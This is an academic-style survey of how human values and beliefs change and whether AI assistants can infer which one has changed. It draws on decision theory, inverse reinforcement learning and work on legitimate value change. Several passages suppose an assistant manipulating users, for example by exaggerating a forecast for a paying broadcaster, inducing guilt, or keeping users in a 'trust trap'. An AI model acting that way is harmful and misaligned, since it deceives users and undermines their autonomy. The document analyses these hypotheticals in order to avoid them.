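These results show that institutions shape preferences, but they don't always show that institutions shape values. Bowles defines preferences broadly, as reasons for behaviour, and includes habits and a person's sense of their own effectiveness, which is at least partly a belief. A worker with more control over the job may have learned that speaking up gets results, and gone into local politics for that reason. Bowles says that few of the effects in his survey have evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic.

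In *Endogenous Social Preferences*, Carpenter (2005) later tried to distinguish two effects of markets in the laboratory. Competition encouraged opportunistic behaviour, and the market institution also made participants care less about others. Markets also shape preferences in some theoretical models. In *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*, for example, people's attitudes to risk depend on the market risks they have faced.

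Bowles compares acquiring a preference to picking up an accent, which usually happens without anyone intending it. He also models how a preference can persist because it is common. Suppose that people have one of two competing traits, x and y, and that they copy both what is successful and what is popular. The shares stay constant when

b_y − b_x = ασ(p − k) / (1 − α),

where b_x and b_y are the benefits of the two traits, p is the share of people with x, α is the weight people give to popularity, σ is the strength of the pull towards the popular trait, and k is the share at which popularity favours neither. With α = 0.5, σ = 1 and k = 0.5, trait x can keep a share of 80% while bringing 0.3 less benefit than y. So when a user takes on the values of the people around them, an assistant should not assume that they have discovered something that suits them better.

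### Experiences that change the person

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks how anyone can choose rationally when the choice may change what they care about. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without having it, such as the taste of a fruit unlike any they have eaten. It is personally transformative if it changes their core preferences. Paul thinks having a first child is often both. Prospective parents cannot calculate the expected utility of having a child, because they cannot know what it would be like for them. Their present values are not enough to decide the question either, because having a child may change those values. Paul suggests that they could base the choice partly on whether they want to discover who they would become.

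One objection is that not knowing what an experience is like is a lack of information, which decision theory can handle by assigning probabilities to how good the experience might be, as in the string quartet example. Other parents' reports could inform those probabilities, although Paul doubts that the average experience of others can stand in for knowing one's own.

The objection works against the claim that people cannot assign any expected utility to a new experience, but not against the claim that their values may change. For example, a woman who does not want children might receive a perfect preview of her life as a mother, including how much she would love the child. If the preview makes her want a child, she had lacked information. If she still does not want one, but later has a child and would give up almost anything for it, her values have changed.

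A preview vivid enough to convey that love might also produce it. She might then be unable to acquire accurate beliefs while keeping her present values, and informed preferences require both. An assistant could still tell her what parents report, but it could not assume there is a settled answer to what she would want if she knew everything.

### Changing one's values on purpose

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard examines how people acquire new values gradually and for reasons. She describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. For now the student finds much of it dull, and may have to promise herself a treat for sitting through a symphony. She knows that her reasons for listening fall short, and she expects to understand better later why the music is worth hearing. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning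 that they anticipate a value the person cannot yet fully grasp. Stigler and Becker's listener wanted music appreciation from the start and became more efficient at producing it, whereas Callard's student is trying to become someone who wants it for its own sake.

A defender of fixed values might say that the student has wanted to be a cultured person all along. Callard replies that someone with a settled goal would only need to achieve it, while the student expects her present idea of the goal to prove inadequate and wants to improve on it. This seems right about the student's attitude, but the attitude can mislead. A cult recruit may also take his boredom and doubts as signs that he does not understand yet, and feel his insight growing as the doubts fade.

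If Callard is right, some value changes are also a kind of learning, although the student learns what is good about music, not a fact about the consequences of listening to it. The student might give every string quartet a low rating and still want the assistant to keep suggesting them, but an assistant that went by ratings alone would stop.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

If values change, anyone who makes a long-term decision has to decide whose values count. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes treating this like a group decision in which the members are one person's past, present and future selves. Each outcome gets a weighted average of their utilities:

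U = a × u(past) + b × u(present) + c × u(future), where a + b + c = 1.

The person then chooses the option with the highest expected U. Suppose that someone saved for years to buy a house in the country, now prefers the city, and would come to love country life after moving there. Their selves might score the two outcomes like this:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the country | 8 | 4 | 9 |
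| Stay in the city | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The city wins by 6.6 to 5.9 with weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, but the country wins by 6.8 to 6.2 with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. So the choice of weights can change which option wins, and Pettigrew leaves people some freedom in setting them. The method also requires a common scale, on which a future enthusiast's 9 means as much as a 9 would today.

Another problem is that the future column contains two different people, the one who moved and the one who stayed, and only one of them will exist. A drug that made the person delighted with anything would raise their future score for any option, so the rule can favour becoming easy to please. The problem would be worse for an AI system that followed the rule while also influencing its users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a different worry, that adding up the preferences of a person's "time-slices" ignores the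 practical unity that makes the slices one person.

### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate the changes that better information can explain from those it cannot. When people are learning what they like, or their factual beliefs change, an assistant can aim at their informed preferences. Developers might extend this approach by modelling what people would want if they thought harder about their values.

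This does not help with what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call genuine value change, which happens through drift, volition or transformation. People can drift into new values without choosing them, change their values deliberately, for instance by practising an art to appreciate it better, or go through a transformation of the kind Paul describes. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the later preferences in these cases are in no sense more informed or rational than the earlier ones, so an assistant cannot choose between them by asking which rest on better information. Callard would disagree about deliberate change, since her student hopes to end up understanding music better than she does now.

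They also discuss people whose preferences adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Someone with few opportunities may stop wanting more, and an assistant that simply accepted this preference would help keep their situation the same. A system that serves whatever a person currently prefers also risks shifting or manipulating those preferences.

They propose asking how a good assistant would behave. It would not assume it knows what the person wants, or that a preference from one context carries over to another. When someone must choose between options that are hard to compare, such as whether to have a child, it would help them make an informed choice without claiming to know which option is better. It would put the person's values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict. It would also let those values change through exploration, reflection, volition or even drift, without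 manipulating or restricting them. For the user who has read the evidence and still wants lentils, this means planning good lentil dinners and not bringing up the case for beef every week.

Drift is harder to handle. A user who gradually stops seeing friends may have come to prefer solitude, or may have adapted to an assistant that is always available. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want assistants to support only change that comes about in "normatively acceptable" ways. They concede that it is not obvious which ways are acceptable, and think society will have to decide collectively what counts as good assistance.

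## The view that behaviour alone cannot show which of the two changed

A user who gradually stops seeing friends may have come to prefer solitude, or may still want company but have come to believe that these friends find them dull. On the sceptical view, nothing the user does could show which. This is a claim about identification, meaning that even unlimited data could not single out one explanation, so it differs from a shortage of data, which more observation would fix. The view rests on mathematical results from decision theory, econometrics and machine learning, in which quite different beliefs and values produce exactly the same behaviour.

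### Bets on things that matter

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to measure beliefs through bets. Someone who will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains seems to think rain has a 30% chance, but this follows only if a dollar is worth as much to them on a wet day as on a dry one. Economists use the term "state-dependent utility" for cases where the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world.

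*An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) gives the example of a football fan who can watch a match in an open stadium or at home on television, and does not know whether it will rain. Suppose the fan starts with the beliefs and utilities in the top row of this table. The expected utility is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 12 = 6 for the stadium and 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 for home, so the fan usually goes to the stadium. A year later the fan usually stays at home, and the lower rows give two explanations.

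| | Chance of rain | Stadium, rain | Stadium, dry | Home, rain | Home, dry | Score of stadium | Score of home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1/2 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Later, after belief change | 2/3 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Later, after value change | 1/2 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The fan may have come to expect more rain, or may expect as much rain as before but dislike getting wet more strongly and enjoy a dry afternoon in the stadium less. The scores are the same in both cases, so the choices are too.

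To get from the middle row to the bottom one, halve the chance of rain to 1/3 and double every utility in the rain. Each product of probability and utility stays the same. The probabilities now add up to only 2/3, so multiply them by 1.5 and divide all the utilities by 1.5. The same method works for any beliefs that rule nothing out. Suppose a person has probabilities p(s) and gets utility u(s, x) from outcome x in state s. Someone with different probabilities q(s) will make exactly the same choices if their utilities are

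v(s, x) = u(s, x) × p(s) / q(s),

because q(s) cancels when probability multiplies utility. The economist Jacques Drèze describes probabilities and utility scales in this situation as "jointly, but not separately, identified".

Offering the fan more options does not help. A pub with a big screen might be worth 9 in the rain and 6 on a dry day to the fan whose beliefs changed, which gives it a score of 8. If it is worth 12 and 4 to the fan whose values changed, it also scores 8. Smoked fish could separate the two explanations in the dinner example only because the example assumed that the user's belief about fish had not changed and that harm from fish mattered to the user as much as harm from beef.

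*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and who thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She values extra money far more if he is well enough to enjoy it with her, so she will pay at most $10,000 for an insurance policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her either way will conclude that she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovering. Her choice fits her real belief if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers. Paying her for an accurate forecast would not reveal her belief either, because the value of that payment to her also depends on whether he recovers. Under a common scoring rule, which pays more the closer a forecast comes to what happens, she would then do best to report 90%.

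Leonard Savage, who developed the best-known theory of how choices reveal beliefs, wrote to Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". Other theorists have denied that it is serious, because all the combinations of beliefs and utilities that fit a person's choices predict the same bets. Tsakas replies that people often want to know a belief for purposes other than predicting bets. The husband's employer, for example, might want to know how likely he is to recover. An assistant might want to know whether a better forecast could get the football fan to return to the stadium.

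Most proposed solutions need more information than ordinary choices provide. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, add the preferences a person would have under a hypothetical set of probabilities. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) objects that this does not guarantee a unique answer, because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of those probabilities. Drèze and Rustichini hold that observers can separate beliefs from utilities only where the person can influence which state occurs. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, disputes this and argues that the problem is less severe for some alternatives to expected utility theory.

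### Choices with later consequences

Much of what people do with an assistant also affects their later options, which adds unknowns. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that infer preferences from sequences of choices. Both describe a person's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the person is in some state and takes an action, which brings a reward and affects the probabilities of the next state, called transition probabilities. The person wants a high total reward, but a reward one step later counts only δ times as much, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1.

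Suppose an assistant helps a user plan their evenings. On any evening the user is rested, tired or ill, and either exercises or stays in. After long observation the assistant knows exactly how often the user exercises in each state, which gives it three probabilities. With |S| states and |A| actions, Rawat and Rust count the unknowns as

1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|.

Here that makes 1 + 3 + 18 = 22 unknowns: the discount factor, the rewards for exercising in each of the three states, with staying in as a fixed reference point, and the 18 transition probabilities the user believes in, one for each combination of tonight's state, tonight's action and tomorrow's state. Since tomorrow's three probabilities must add up to one, only 12 of the 18 can vary freely. The total falls to 16, which is still too many to work out from three numbers.

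A user who stops exercising when tired may enjoy exercise less than before, care less about the future, or now believe that exercising when tired will make them ill. The first two would be value changes, and the third would be a belief change.

Behaviour reveals the difference in long-run value between two actions. Under the same logistic rule as in the Bradley-Terry model, for a user who exercises on 73% of tired evenings, exercising has a long-run value 1 higher than not exercising. The long-run value of an action is tonight's reward plus δ times the expected value of everything that follows. Behaviour alone does not show how much of the difference comes from enjoying exercise and how much from the benefits the user expects.

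### Rewards that fit equally well

This example models the choice on a single evening, with δ set to 1 for simplicity. One user dislikes exercise, which has a reward of −1 against 0 for staying in, but gets a reward of 4 from feeling fit the next day. This user thinks the chance of feeling fit is 75% after exercise and 25% after staying in, so exercise is worth −1 + 0.75 × 4 = 2 and staying in is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1. Another user does not care about feeling fit, but enjoys exercise (a reward of 2) more than staying in (1). The two options have the same values for both users, so both exercise on 73% of evenings.

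These two sets of rewards differ by what Andrew Ng and colleagues in 1999 called potential-based reward shaping. Give each state s a number h(s), called its potential, and change the reward for action a to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ × E[h(next state)] − h(s),

where E is the average over the states the person expects. In effect, the person receives an advance on the potential of the next state and pays that potential back on leaving it. Over a long sequence, on average, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which no choice can affect. Behaviour therefore stays the same whatever the potentials are. In the example, feeling fit has a potential of 4 and every other state has a potential of 0. This moves the whole benefit of feeling fit from the next day to the evening before, where it looks like enjoyment of exercise.

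Whether the advance and the repayment cancel depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose the user starts a medicine and learns that, while taking it, they have a 25% chance of feeling fit whether or not they exercise. For someone who exercises for the benefits, exercise is now worth −1 + 0.25 × 4 = 0 and staying in is still worth 1, so they exercise on only 27% of evenings. Someone who enjoys exercise still exercises on 73% of evenings. The advance still reflects the old probabilities, so it no longer matches the repayment.

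A system that wrongly assumed the user exercised for enjoyment, rather than for the benefits, would therefore predict that the medicine would make no difference. When the rate fell to 27%, it would have to infer that the user had come to dislike exercise, although only their beliefs had changed.

Rawat and Rust also give an extreme case, in which a system sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. These rewards will always fit the behaviour perfectly, but using them amounts to assuming that people do everything for its own sake and never for what it leads to.

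### When the person may be irrational

These examples assume that people pursue their rewards sensibly, apart from random lapses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner", a procedure that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner includes biases, forgetfulness, short-sightedness and false beliefs. They also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so a longer record of behaviour would add nothing.

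Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because some planner will always produce that behaviour from those rewards. The user who gave up beef might want to be healthy and avoid what seems harmful. They might also want nothing in particular and act from habit, or want to fall ill but consistently choose actions that work against that goal.

A system can therefore explain any change in behaviour by a new planner with the old rewards, as Stigler and Becker would prefer, or by new rewards with the old planner, as long as that planner can produce the new behaviour. The choice between these explanations matters for what the system does next. Whatever it does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make the resulting loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

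Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that preferring the simplest explanation, a common way around results of this kind, does not work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour must contain enough information to produce it, so their program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. But a program that already produces the behaviour needs only a little more code to produce an absurd explanation, such as that the person cares about nothing and the planner just outputs what they do, or that they want, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing. Such explanations are therefore among the simplest.

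The correct explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple. If the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of the reward it is given, the behaviour stays the same. So we cannot use simplicity to tell someone who wants to be healthy from someone who wants to be ill and systematically acts against that wish.

These arguments assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct explanation has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the correct explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, but they argue for this without proving it. For example, they point out that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine, and a correct planner would have to include the exact strength of each such effect. This is plausible, but the mirror image is enough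 to make the case against relying on simplicity.

### A slightly wrong model of the person

Real systems assume a model of human behaviour instead of considering every possible planner. They usually assume that people choose the best option, or that they choose better options more often. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask what can be inferred when the model is right, and how wrong it can be before those inferences become unreliable.

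If people follow the logistic rule exactly, and the system knows the transition probabilities and discount factor behind their choices, it can learn enough to correctly rank all possible ways of behaving in the same environment. Several reward functions still fit, but the differences between them don't affect that ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change even slightly, a good result is no longer guaranteed. Reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can differ in the new environment by 1, the maximum on the paper's scale of disagreement from 0 to 1.

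Reward shaping helps explain this surprising result, because potentials can be arbitrarily large. If feeling fit had a potential of 400 instead of 4, an error of one percentage point in the probability of feeling fit after exercise would shift the comparison with staying in by 4, enough to reverse a lead of 1. Rewards that extreme are implausible, so the theorem describes a worst case. A system with sensible expectations about what people want would rule out most such cases, but those expectations would themselves be assumptions.

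Mistakes in the behavioural model also matter. A system that assumes the logistic rule can misjudge how reliably the person picks the better option and still recover the right ranking. But the rule itself has to be right for the system to rank all ways of behaving correctly. If the system only needs to find the best one, it is enough that the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. A system that assumes people always act optimally has no such margin for error.

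Skalse and Abate also find that a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. People act on the transition probabilities they believe in, so a system that is slightly wrong about someone's beliefs can be very wrong about their values. It may therefore mistake a small belief change for a large value change.

### Why a longer record is not enough

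Collecting feedback for years does not settle whether the user's values or beliefs changed. If the user stays the same, more evenings of feedback only improve the estimates of the same three exercise rates. If the user changes every month, each month adds three new rates and up to sixteen new unknowns, so after a year the system has 36 rates and up to 192 unknowns.

Ruling out one kind of change still leaves too many unknowns. There are 4 + 12 × 12 = 148 if values stay fixed all year, and 12 + 12 × 4 = 60 if beliefs do. So even if the system knew which of the two had changed, it could not work out what the user now believed or valued. Further assumptions, such as that beliefs follow a known rule of learning, would lower these numbers. Differences between months can also help, but only if the system knows something about their cause, for example that a medicine has changed the effects of exercise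 while the user's tastes have stayed the same.

A thorough interview at the start would help for a time, but once the user's behaviour changed, the system would again have to decide whether to revise its picture of their beliefs or of their values. Estimates are also imprecise in practice, because a month has only about thirty evenings and the user may be ill on just two or three of them. Combining several months gives more data but mixes evenings from before and after a change.

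### What assumptions can do

People nevertheless judge each other's beliefs and values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them would let data settle the rest. Karni and Schmeidler took a similar view of Kenneth Arrow's 1974 claim that observation cannot separate tastes from beliefs when utility depends on the state. In their opinion, whether Arrow was right depends on how far one can reasonably restrict people's behaviour.

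The results rule out inference without assumptions, and every practical inference makes some. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and then infer rewards. A tennis study that Rawat and Rust cite does the reverse. It assumes that players want to win and infers what servers believe about their chances.

The conclusion can depend on which assumption the system makes. If the misleading article led the user to avoid beef, a system that assumed rational expectations would have to conclude that the user now cared more about health. If it instead assumed fixed values, it would conclude, correctly in this case, that the user's beliefs had changed.

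The sceptics are therefore right that behaviour alone cannot show whether values or beliefs changed, but this is a reason to examine assumptions rather than give up. Some assumptions are very safe, such as that a tennis player wants to win or that a fan's dislike of rain has not tripled since last week. Assuming that someone's values stayed the same over five years in which they became a parent, or that their beliefs were accurate throughout, is much riskier. Long-run feedback is harder to interpret partly because the safest assumptions cover short periods.

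In *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, Baccelli (2017) argues that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility needs preferences that "extend beyond choices". An assistant can ask the fan why they stayed at home, whereas an economist who observes only bets cannot. But the answer is also behaviour, and using it requires assuming that people are honest and know their own reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

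Some tasks don't require working out which explanation is right. If the system only has to predict whether the fan will go to the next match, and nothing else has changed, both explanations in the table lead to the same prediction. Rawat and Rust also report that some predictions about new circumstances are the same under all the rewards that fit the behaviour. The assistant has to choose between the explanations when the right action depends on which one is true, as when it decides whether to show the fan a better forecast.

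## The view that how a change came about matters more than its kind

An assistant could show the football fan an accurate forecast, or it could exaggerate the chance of rain because a broadcaster pays its developer for viewers. Either would change only the fan's beliefs, but the fan would have good reason to complain about the exaggeration. Value changes differ in the same way. The assistant might introduce the fan to cricket, which they come to love, or it might make them feel guilty whenever they leave the house. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that sorting changes into beliefs and values is the wrong place to start. They argue that the boundary is less clear than it looks, and that even a clear boundary would not separate acceptable changes from unacceptable ones.

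### Desires as beliefs about what is good

For Hume, a basic desire is not a belief. A rival view, the desire-as-belief thesis, holds that a rational person desires something exactly as strongly as they believe it to be good. If they are 70% sure that a concert would be good, their desire to go has a strength of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If this view is right, every change of values comes with a change of belief about what is good. The new parent who cares more about health would have changed their opinion about how much health matters, and the new opinion could be wrong.

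David Lewis, in *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted in 1999), discusses a department that has to hire one of two philosophers. Neiss is an old friend and good company, while Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. One member votes for Meane, believing this would be good for the department. An opponent of Hume would say that a belief moved the member against all desire. Lewis answers that the member also had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, which moves people without making them enthusiastic.

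Lewis then argues that the thesis conflicts with the standard theory of how rational people learn. His 1988 proof concerns evidence that shifts a person's probabilities without making the person certain of anything. Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that such evidence changes the probability that something is good by one kind of formula and its desirability by another, so the two can stay equal only in trivial cases. Lewis later called this proof needlessly complicated and published a simpler one in 1996. Let A be "Meane gets the job" and G be "it would be good for Meane to get the job".

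1. According to the thesis, the voter's desire for A equals the probability of G.
2. Lewis assumes that learning that A is true does not change how much the voter desires A. This assumption is called invariance.
3. The thesis must still hold after the voter learns A. The probability of G must therefore be the same before and after, which means that A cannot be evidence for or against G.
4. But the voter can easily learn something that turns A into evidence about G.

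Suppose the voter at first gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. A trusted colleague then says that if the department turns Meane down, it will be making a mistake. Taken literally, this rules out one combination and leaves the other three equally likely.

| | At first | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Meane is hired, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane is hired, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
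| Meane is not hired, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane is not hired, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Chance that hiring Meane is good | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The same chance once the voter learns that Meane is hired | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the thesis, the voter's desire is 2/3 after the remark. If the voter then hears that Meane has the job, that desire falls to 1/2, which violates invariance.

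Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reply that the trouble comes from mixing facts with values, as the colleague's remark does. They describe each possible world by its ordinary facts, such as who gets the job, and its evaluative facts, such as what would be good. If a person treats the two as independent, the probability of a world is

P(world) = P(ordinary facts) × P(evaluative facts).

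If a person thinks that ordinary facts and what is good are unconnected, learning such a fact never changes their opinion of what is good, and the thesis is consistent with invariance. If they think the two are connected, we shouldn't expect their desires to stay the same when they learn something, so invariance is implausible. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) rejects invariance altogether. In the decision theory that Lewis used, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, so it matters that something a person already knows is no longer news.

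These replies make Lewis's proof much less damaging, but they do not remove the boundary between beliefs and values. Bradley and List's reply depends on a division between factual and evaluative beliefs. In the dinner example, p would be a factual belief about beef and w would express an evaluative belief about the importance of health, and an assistant would still have to find out which had changed. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* also points out that the thesis requires only that rational people keep their desires in line with their beliefs about the good. The thesis does not make those desires and beliefs a single state of mind, so followers of Hume can accept it.

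The thesis would matter more for how an assistant responds to a value change. If caring more about health is partly an opinion about what is good, the opinion could be mistaken, and there would be less reason to correct only factual errors. Whether it is mistaken depends on what "good" means. Hájek and Pettit suggest that the word may refer partly to the person's own state of mind, in which case Lewis's proofs fail because they assume that its meaning stays fixed. A user who calls an answer good in January and bad in June might then have been right both times.

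### Preferences that people construct as they choose

Psychologists have also questioned whether people have a definite preference before someone asks for it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 173 students choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The bets were worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour later, the students set the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

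The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they later priced the safer bet higher only 6% of the time. Carelessness would not produce such a lopsided pattern. The students were not indifferent either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they went on to reverse them. In a further experiment, fourteen students played for real money and had several chances to reconsider their answers. When they chose the safer bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time.

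Lichtenstein and Slovic explain this by saying that someone who prices a bet starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. Someone who chooses between two bets has no such starting point and pays more attention to the odds.

The students' beliefs and values need not have changed during that hour, because the odds and prizes were printed in front of them. But other experiments suggest that the weight people give to something they care about can also depend on how they are asked. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes a choice between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose directly, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in so that the programmes were equally attractive. Only 4% of their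 answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. The two methods would give an observer very different estimates of how much money these people would spend to save a life.

A developer who switched from comparisons to star ratings could therefore see the ranking of two answers reverse even though no rater had changed. Collecting more ratings would not average out this noise. There may not even be a true ranking for either method to depart from.

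The findings do not show that people invent all their preferences on the spot. Slovic is writing about important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as those about jobs or surgery. Someone who has eaten beef for thirty years hardly has to construct an opinion of it. *Values and preferences*, a review of this research, argues that whether preferences are constructed depends on what "constructed" means. If it means only that preferences vary with context, they are always constructed. Two teams of economists also eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A defender of stable preferences could say that practice helped these traders find out what they really wanted, but they may simply have learned to be consistent to avoid the penalties.

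If people do form a preference while answering, whoever asks the question has some responsibility for the result. Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about informed consent in medicine. MacLean argues that a doctor who explains and frames the options is already helping to construct the patient's preference, even though doctors often see their role as giving patients the facts and leaving the decision to them. He says doctors should give this help consciously and without dominating the patient. An assistant that helps someone choose a treatment is in much the same position.

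### Legitimate and illegitimate change

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann applies this concern with process to values. She argues that human values are malleable, that people can acquire new ones in legitimate or illegitimate ways, and that AI systems increasingly influence how this happens. The problem of legitimate value change is to build systems that neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

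Ammann illustrates the difference with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely until he hears what his friend hears in the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love the music. Finley has no particular opinion of jazz, but a recommender system keeps showing them videos about it, and within weeks they are obsessed.

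Ammann looks for the difference between Daniel and Elsa in how their values changed, since all three end up with the same value. Political philosophers similarly call a government legitimate because of how it came to power. This approach also avoids having to decide whether the earlier or the later self is the better judge of the new value.

Ammann proposes judging the legitimacy of a value change by how far the person determined the process themselves and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any point, whereas the cult worked to take that ability away from Elsa. Finley falls in between. Nobody coerced them, but they did not set out to like jazz, and a company designed the system to serve its own interests, possibly in ways that encourage compulsive viewing. Ammann accepts that legitimacy may come in degrees and presents the criteria as a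 starting point.

These considerations also apply to beliefs. A fan who does not know that the forecast is false cannot correct course, and someone who changes their mind after reading good evidence has determined the result about as much as Daniel did. So someone who was deceived has a similar complaint to someone whose values were manipulated. Their situations may still differ afterwards, because learning the truth can undo a deception, while someone with new values may not want the old ones back.

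The second criterion would rule out some changes that seem legitimate. Parents cannot reverse the process once they have a child, but few people would call their new love for the child illegitimate. Some worthwhile changes may require giving up the option of turning back, as when someone enters a treatment programme that they know they will want to leave. The criterion could allow for such cases by requiring only that the person gave up the option freely. But whether they did so freely depends on what they knew. A patient who takes an antidepressant, understanding that it may alter what they care about, has chosen that change in a way that a patient given a misleading leaflet has not.

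### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran express the concern with process as mathematical constraints. They build on Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), a model in which a person's reward function can change and the system can influence it. Carroll and colleagues combine beliefs and rewards in one cognitive state, whereas Kanwal and Tran record beliefs and preferences separately. They also separate what the system does from how it presents options, because designers control the presentation and should answer for its effects.

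The system tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole period, as far as it can estimate it, within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: it should limit conflict between the person's passing wants, practical goals, sense of identity and abstract values.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, the person should not look back and wish that things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence: it should not move the person's preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
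- Epistemic integrity: it should not, on average, increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Reflective endorsement would not protect Elsa, who now approves of what happened to her. Bounded influence is meant to catch such cases. It compares the preferences that the system expects the person to have with those it would expect under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. In a simple version with one preference, the concern for health w, the total influence is

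the sum over all months of |w with the assistant − w under the baseline|.

The system has to keep this total within a budget. Suppose the budget is 5, w would have stayed at 2, and a conversation in the first month raises it to 2.5 for good. The gap of 0.5 counts again every month, so after ten months it uses up the whole budget, even if the assistant never mentions health again. A fixed budget would therefore eventually rule out any lasting influence, however small. Kanwal and Tran also set a limit meant to control the speed of change, but their formula caps the size of the gap in any one month, so it treats a sudden jump the same as a slow drift to the same point. Both problems look fixable, for example by counting only new changes in the gap.

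Choosing a baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education one might compare an AI system with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for people whose existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, since leaving them alone may protect what limits their freedom.

### The harm of holding people back

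Limits on influence could lead developers to tie an assistant closely to what the user has valued so far. But this could itself influence the user. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study the risk in a model where each person has an assistant with its own picture of their values. At every step:

1. The assistant's picture moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's present values.
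2. The user's values move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture, because the user relies on its advice.
3. The user's values also move a fraction k of the way towards those that would serve them best in present conditions.

Conditions change too, for instance as the population ages. Suppose that the best values for the conditions move steadily by v at every step. If we leave out random exploration and the influence of other people, both of which the full model includes, the user ends up trailing behind by

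lag = (v / k) × (1 + α / λ).

With v = 0.01 and k = 0.1, a user without an assistant has a lag of 0.1. An assistant with α = 0.2 that updates slowly (λ = 0.05) raises the lag to 0.5. If it updates four times as fast (λ = 0.2), the lag falls to 0.2. An assistant can therefore hold its user back without favouring any values of its own, because its picture of the user's values is outdated.

Users in the model might not notice, because how much they rely on the assistant depends only on how well its picture matches their values. They can go on trusting it while they and the assistant both fall further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

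The model assumes this pull on users' values and does not measure it in real people. It also assumes that each set of conditions has a set of values that suits it best. Tomašev and colleagues do not offer this as an ethical standard, and note that resisting social change can be a moral duty. A user whose values lag may be stuck or may be acting on principle, and the formula gives the same result in both cases. Even so, the model gives good reason not to treat a user whose values have not changed as proof that an assistant has done no harm.

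### Who decides, and on what information

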